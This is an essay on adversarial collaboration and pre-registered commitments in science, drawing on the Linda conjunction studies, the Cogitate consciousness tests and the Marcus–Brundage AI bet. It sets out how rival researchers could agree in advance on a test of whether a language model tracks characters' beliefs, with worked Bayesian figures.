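In the early 1980s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Anne Treisman disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman describes how he would design an experiment and get Treisman to agree beforehand that a certain result would contradict her theory. When he obtained that result, she would explain within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when a test she had designed went against his theory. He called this sudden cleverness the "15 IQ point benefit".

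Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to work out what a theory predicts than to imagine a small change to it that would produce an unexpected result. Before the experiment they can't think of such a change, so they accept the test as fair. Afterwards they can find one much more easily by working backwards from the result. Someone who goes back on an agreement about a test may therefore be honest.

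Kahneman's remedy was adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports one such study, about a fictional woman, Linda, who is an outspoken philosophy graduate and cares about social justice. Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to some group. Those asked about "bank tellers and feminists" tended to give higher numbers than those asked about "bank tellers", which makes no sense if everyone in the first group is also in the second. Kahneman thought people were judging by how well Linda matched the description. Ralph Hertwig thought some of them read "and" as in "we invited friends and colleagues", which includes people who are only one or the other. Hertwig predicted that the effect would disappear if the phrase used "and are" instead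 of "and", while Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

Barbara Mellers, whom both Kahneman and Hertwig trusted, collected the data. The first experiment favoured Kahneman, with an average estimate of 40.2 for the "and are" phrase and 24.6 for bank tellers. Each side could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig removed an unrelated group that participants had also been judging, and the effect vanished (21.8 against 21.4). Kahneman added five unrelated groups and a ranking task, and the effect returned (22.8 against 14.3). Each man's own experiment had supported him, and they still disagreed. In 2021, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to the entry on *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* in FORRT's catalogue of replications, they again found the effect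 for Linda, but not for James, the other character in the original study, and they found no support for Hertwig's explanation.

Mellers and colleagues published a protocol based on the experience. Each side should say beforehand how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect, and an arbiter should record the answer so nobody can misremember it later. The arbiter also controls the data and may publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side gets one further experiment to test any ideas it has afterwards.

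Adversarial collaboration improves studies more reliably than it changes minds. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side. Almost all said they would collaborate this way again, but people whose collaborations had collapsed did not reply to the survey.

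Isch and colleagues recommend combining adversarial collaboration with registered reports, papers that a journal accepts based on their methods before the researchers collect any data. The journal then can't reject a study because its results are dull or muddled, as those of adversarial collaborations often are. But acceptance in advance doesn't stop the researchers or their critics from reinterpreting the results later.

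### Two theories of consciousness

The most ambitious test of this kind, by the Cogitate consortium, compared two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and that network is probably towards the back of the brain. The consortium included proponents of both theories and researchers committed to neither. Its leader, Lucia Melloni, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that adversaries agree beforehand to be willing to change their minds if the results go against them.

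*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out an unusually thorough plan. It sorted the possible outcomes into successes, failures, and less conclusive failures that might come from the limits of the methods. Neutral laboratories then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letters for up to 1.5 seconds.

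*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports that predictions of both theories failed. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. In the planned analysis, none of 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed that pattern. The same method found such bursts in visual areas, which makes it hard to argue that the equipment missed the second burst. Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image lasted, but those areas did not. Only 12 electrodes covered the early visual areas that mattered for this prediction, so the theorists could still blame the result on poor coverage.

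Both camps wrote their own interpretations, and the consortium declined to give a verdict. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace theorists have also published a separate reading of the data. The consortium had expected this. Ferrante and colleagues point out that either camp could change its claim about which brain areas are involved and keep its central idea, since the experiment tested the claim and not the idea. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that such projects take years and cost millions, yet may not eliminate any theory, because scientists normally revise theories in response to new data. A cheaper improvement would have been to ask each camp beforehand which of its central beliefs, if any, it would give up if its predictions failed.

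### A bet on ten tasks

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI systems can do eight of them. Some are things an ordinary adult can do, such as following the plot of a new film. Others would stretch the most talented people, such as writing a Pulitzer-calibre book with little or no human help. Marcus staked $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000. Both men also promised to donate the same sums whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities.

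A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide. Ten separate systems, each built for one task, wouldn't count, and a success should require no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The last task, turning published proofs into a form a computer can check, has already needed clarification, and a system must now succeed on all 20 of 20 papers. Each paper may rely only on mathematics that formal libraries already contain or that takes little extra reading.

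The bet is still open. Soon after it began, 54 forecasters answering the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. Marcus (2026) returned to the ten tasks in September, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, and still emphasised what machines can't do, such as avoid making things up. Since then, the proofs of autumn 2026 have made the wording of one task more important, which asks for "Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and people disagree about how much help the systems had, so the judges may have to decide what the two men meant.

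Another bet leaves much less to a judge. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), one side wins if real output per person in the United States rises by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. But no official statistic measures whether a model can follow a plot, so a commitment about language models will need a judge. At best, its terms can reduce how much the judge has to decide.

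Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They do not say what seven would show, or what either of them would stop believing.

### What closed models prevent

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that claims of reasoning by language models are not yet scientific, because nobody can refute them. If a developer says that its model discovered something, the natural way to refute that is to find the discovery in the training data, but outsiders usually can't search those data, and the discovery might be there in another language. The developer may also have updated the model since, so nobody can repeat the experiment. If the developer withholds the transcript, outsiders can't tell how many of the ideas came from the person writing the prompts. And if the developer reports only successful attempts, they can't tell how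 often the model fails.

Mossel would therefore count a discovery as scientifically valid only if the developer published four things:

- the code used to train the model
- the full training data, in searchable form
- the model itself, including its weights
- the complete log of prompts and responses behind the discovery

Mossel calls IBM's Granite models an exception to the usual secrecy, because IBM has released everything on the list except the log, which researchers can produce themselves by running the model.

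The argument is strongest for discoveries that have already happened, as in the dispute over Buckmaster's drafts, and weaker for predictions. If someone predicts that a closed model will solve a new set of puzzles, the model's failure would prove them wrong whatever the training data contain. If the model succeeds, closed data matter more, because they make it harder to rule out that it memorized the answers. To address this, Mossel suggests comparing a model's answers on old knowledge with its answers on knowledge that people worked out only recently.

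A commitment that required all four of Mossel's rules would exclude nearly every leading model, so it would test few of the systems people argue over. A more practical version would require the full log for every model, including failed attempts, and add an open model to the test. Researchers could search the open model's training data for each test item. The developer of a closed model could let the judge run the same search privately.

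### Writing the commitment

Suppose an inflationist and a deflationist want to test whether a model can keep track of who knows what in a story. They should start by describing this capacity without the word "understand". They might define it as the ability to work out what each character in an unfamiliar story of up to 1,000 words believes at any point, including when characters disagree with each other or are wrong about the facts. Both sides should also agree that any method of doing this counts. Otherwise the deflationist could accept the test and later object that the model had used the wrong method.

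Next they name the exact version of the model and specify its token limit, whether it can use tools, and whether it gets one attempt or several. They also need to settle the prompt, since an inflationist could blame a failure on bad instructions. The Cogitate researchers dealt with a similar problem by using a third of their brain scans to refine the analysis and the other two-thirds to test the theories. Both sides could likewise adjust the prompt on a third of the stories, then keep it fixed for the rest.

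People write the stories after the developer finishes training the model. In one, Priya moves a concert from Friday to Saturday and emails everyone except Tom, whose address she has lost. Lena asks Tom's flatmate to tell him, and the flatmate forgets. The model must say which day Tom will turn up (Friday) and which day Lena expects him (Saturday). In a matching version the flatmate remembers, so both answers are Saturday. As in Kosinski's 2024 study, a model gets credit for a story only if it answers every version correctly.

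A story can be new and still follow a familiar plot, so the two sides need a measure of novelty. They could compare embeddings of each story with those of published belief tests and of an open model's training data, and drop any story above an agreed level of similarity. Each side could also remove a few stories it considers too familiar or too confusing, but only before anyone runs the model, so that its choices can't depend on which stories the model gets wrong.

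A group of adults should answer the same questions, with the text in front of them and no time limit, since the model has both advantages. The commitment can then define success by comparison, for instance as a score no more than five points below the adults' average. This also protects both sides from bad questions, because a story that confuses most people lowers the score the model needs.

### Listing the excuses

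Psychologists who register a prediction in advance usually don't list the assumptions it depends on. St Quinton and Trafimow (2025) observe in *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* that researchers can't change a registered prediction later, but if it fails they can still blame an assumption they never wrote down. St Quinton and Trafimow recommend that registration forms include a space for these assumptions, right after the hypotheses. Writing them down may also expose a flaw while there is still time to fix it.

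In a dispute over a language model, each assumption needs a check, and both sides should agree in advance which result would support the excuse.

| Who may use it | Excuse | Check | The excuse stands if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflationist | The wording gives the answers away | Ask the questions without the stories | A model still does much better than chance |
| Deflationist | Similar stories were in the training data | Compare scores on the more and less familiar stories | The score falls below the agreed standard on the less familiar ones |
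| Inflationist | The stories were too long to follow | Ask plain questions about who did what | The model gets many of these wrong too |
| Inflationist | The answer key is wrong | Show disputed answers to new readers | Most readers prefer the model's answer |

The judge should run every check, whatever the model's score. If each side checked only the results it disliked, the deflationist would look for flaws that helped their case only after the model succeeded, and the inflationist only after it failed.

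The judge keeps the stories, records both sides' predictions, runs the model and marks the answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. One arbiter in the survey by Isch and colleagues analysed the data without knowing which data came from which experimental condition. This judge has less discretion than the panel for the Marcus and Brundage bet, because most of the decisions are already written in the document.

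Finally, each side says what it will give up. The inflationist might write, "If the model fails and neither of my excuses stands, I will stop saying that it can track characters' beliefs and stop citing its scores on older belief tests." The deflationist might promise to stop attributing the model's successes on such tests to familiar plots and wording. This part is necessary because, as Cogitate shows, theorists can agree on what would count as a failure without committing to drop anything central if it happens.

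### The worked example in numbers

A promise to "reconsider" is easy to keep without changing anything, so each side should also supply a probability. Suppose the inflationist gives a model with the capacity a 0.9 probability of success, and the deflationist gives a model without it a 0.2 probability. If both accept these figures, a success multiplies the odds that the model has the capacity by 4.5 (0.9/0.2), and a failure multiplies them by 0.125 (0.1/0.8).

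A deflationist who is worried about losing could give a higher figure. With 0.8 instead of 0.2, a success would multiply the odds by only 1.125. But a failure would multiply them by 0.5, so the deflationist would also gain much less from winning. Low confidence can also be honest. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from Intrepid, another collaboration on consciousness, notes that a theory may need extra assumptions to make a prediction about an experiment designed to test its rival, and that the theory's supporters are then less confident in the prediction. The same collaboration's *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* commits the researchers to comparing the registered predictions using a Bayesian method set out beforehand.

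The figures 0.9 and 0.2 already allow for flaws in the test. Suppose both sides think there is a 20% chance that the wording gives the answers away. If it does, a model without the capacity would succeed 80% of the time, and if it doesn't, only 5%. The average is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05, which is 0.2. Suppose they also think there is a 10% chance that the stories are too long for the model to follow. A model with the capacity would then fail 55% of the time if they are too long and 5% if they aren't. Its average failure rate is 0.1, so its success rate is 0.9. Assume, for simplicity, that neither flaw depends on whether the model has the capacity, that giveaway wording doesn't help a model that has it, and that length makes no difference to a model that lacks it.

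The table gives the results, one check at a time, for an inflationist who starts at 80% and a deflationist who starts at 20%.

| Result | Odds multiplied by | Inflationist | Deflationist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, before any check | 4.5 | 95% | 53% |
| Success, and the wording gave answers away | 1.125 | 82% | 22% |
| Success, and the wording did not | 18 | 99% | 82% |
| Failure, before any check | 0.125 | 33% | 3% |
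| Failure, and the stories were too long | 0.69 | 73% | 15% |
| Failure, and they were not | 0.0625 | 20% | 2% |

*Percentages are each person's final probability that the model has the capacity.*

When an excuse passes its check, the result counts for very little. A deflationist who was right about the wording would raise their confidence that the model has the capacity only from 20% to 22% after a success. If the check showed they were wrong, the success would count for more than it did before, and their confidence would rise to 82%, because the most likely way for a model to succeed without the capacity would have been ruled out. Listing an excuse is therefore risky for anyone who doesn't believe it, which should keep the lists short.

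Suppose the model fails, the stories are not too long, and the inflationist says that the writers used rare names that the model splits into odd tokens. This excuse wasn't on the list. It may be true, but with the figure of 0.9 the inflationist already allowed some chance that a model that has the capacity could still fail for reasons nobody thought of. Their probability therefore stays at 20%, and the judge records the new excuse but gives it no weight.

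The inflationist can then use the extra experiment that Kahneman's protocol allows, and predict that the model will succeed on new stories with common names. If both sides keep the original figures, a success multiplies the odds by 4.5 and takes the inflationist from 20% to 53%, while a failure takes them down to about 3%. If the model succeeds with common names but still fails when the writers put the rare names into those new stories, the names probably caused the first failure too, and the judge can give that failure less weight. Likewise, a deflationist who decides after a success that the plots were too much like soap operas would have to predict a failure on some other kind of plot and let the judge test it.

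### Objections

A developer that knows about a test can train its model to pass. The judge can reduce this risk by announcing the capacity being tested and the rules, but not the stories. To prove that nobody changed the stories later, the judge can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a word. The developer could still train the model on thousands of similar stories. That wouldn't matter if the model learned to track beliefs in unfamiliar stories. If it learned only the format, it should do badly when the judge asks the same kinds of question about something else, such as a chain of emails. The two sides could agree to include a second format that the judge chooses in secret.

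Speed is a bigger problem. Cogitate's results appeared more than two years after its protocol, and in that time a language model can go from the best available to obsolete. Mellers and colleagues recommended firm deadlines because delays cause conflict. Language model researchers can work faster than Cogitate did, since most of the work is agreeing on the rules. Once they agree, they can write new stories and test each new model within days. Results for old models still matter for general claims, because a retired model's success refutes "no language model can do this" as well as a current model's would.

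Under the commitment, researchers can still propose new explanations after a surprise, which science needs, but they can't treat them as established before anyone has tested them. Some critics will say that a fixed list of excuses would have stopped Le Verrier from proposing an unseen planet, but the commitment would have allowed his proposal, and Neptune would have met the testing requirement easily. St Quinton and Trafimow describe how this could work between research groups. After one researcher's prediction fails, a second reads the registered assumptions, notices that an important one is missing and reruns the study with that assumption taken into account. If the prediction fails again, the case against the theory is stronger.

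The commitment can't resolve a disagreement about the word "understand". Hertwig and Kahneman ran three experiments that were partly about the meaning of "and", and Isch and colleagues observe that some scientific conflicts are illusory because the two sides use one word for different things. An inflationist might say that a model that tracks Tom's and Lena's beliefs understands the story in an undemanding sense, similar to the sense in which Grzankowski and colleagues would allow that models have beliefs. A deflationist might accept all of the model's scores and reply that understanding a story requires knowing what it is like to miss a concert.

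No set of stories will settle what "understanding" means. But before the test, the two sides can find out whether they disagree about its meaning by asking each other whether any result would change how they use the word. If a deflationist says no, the judge should record that answer with the predictions. The test can still show whether the model tracks beliefs, but neither side could later present the score as evidence about understanding in the deflationist's sense.
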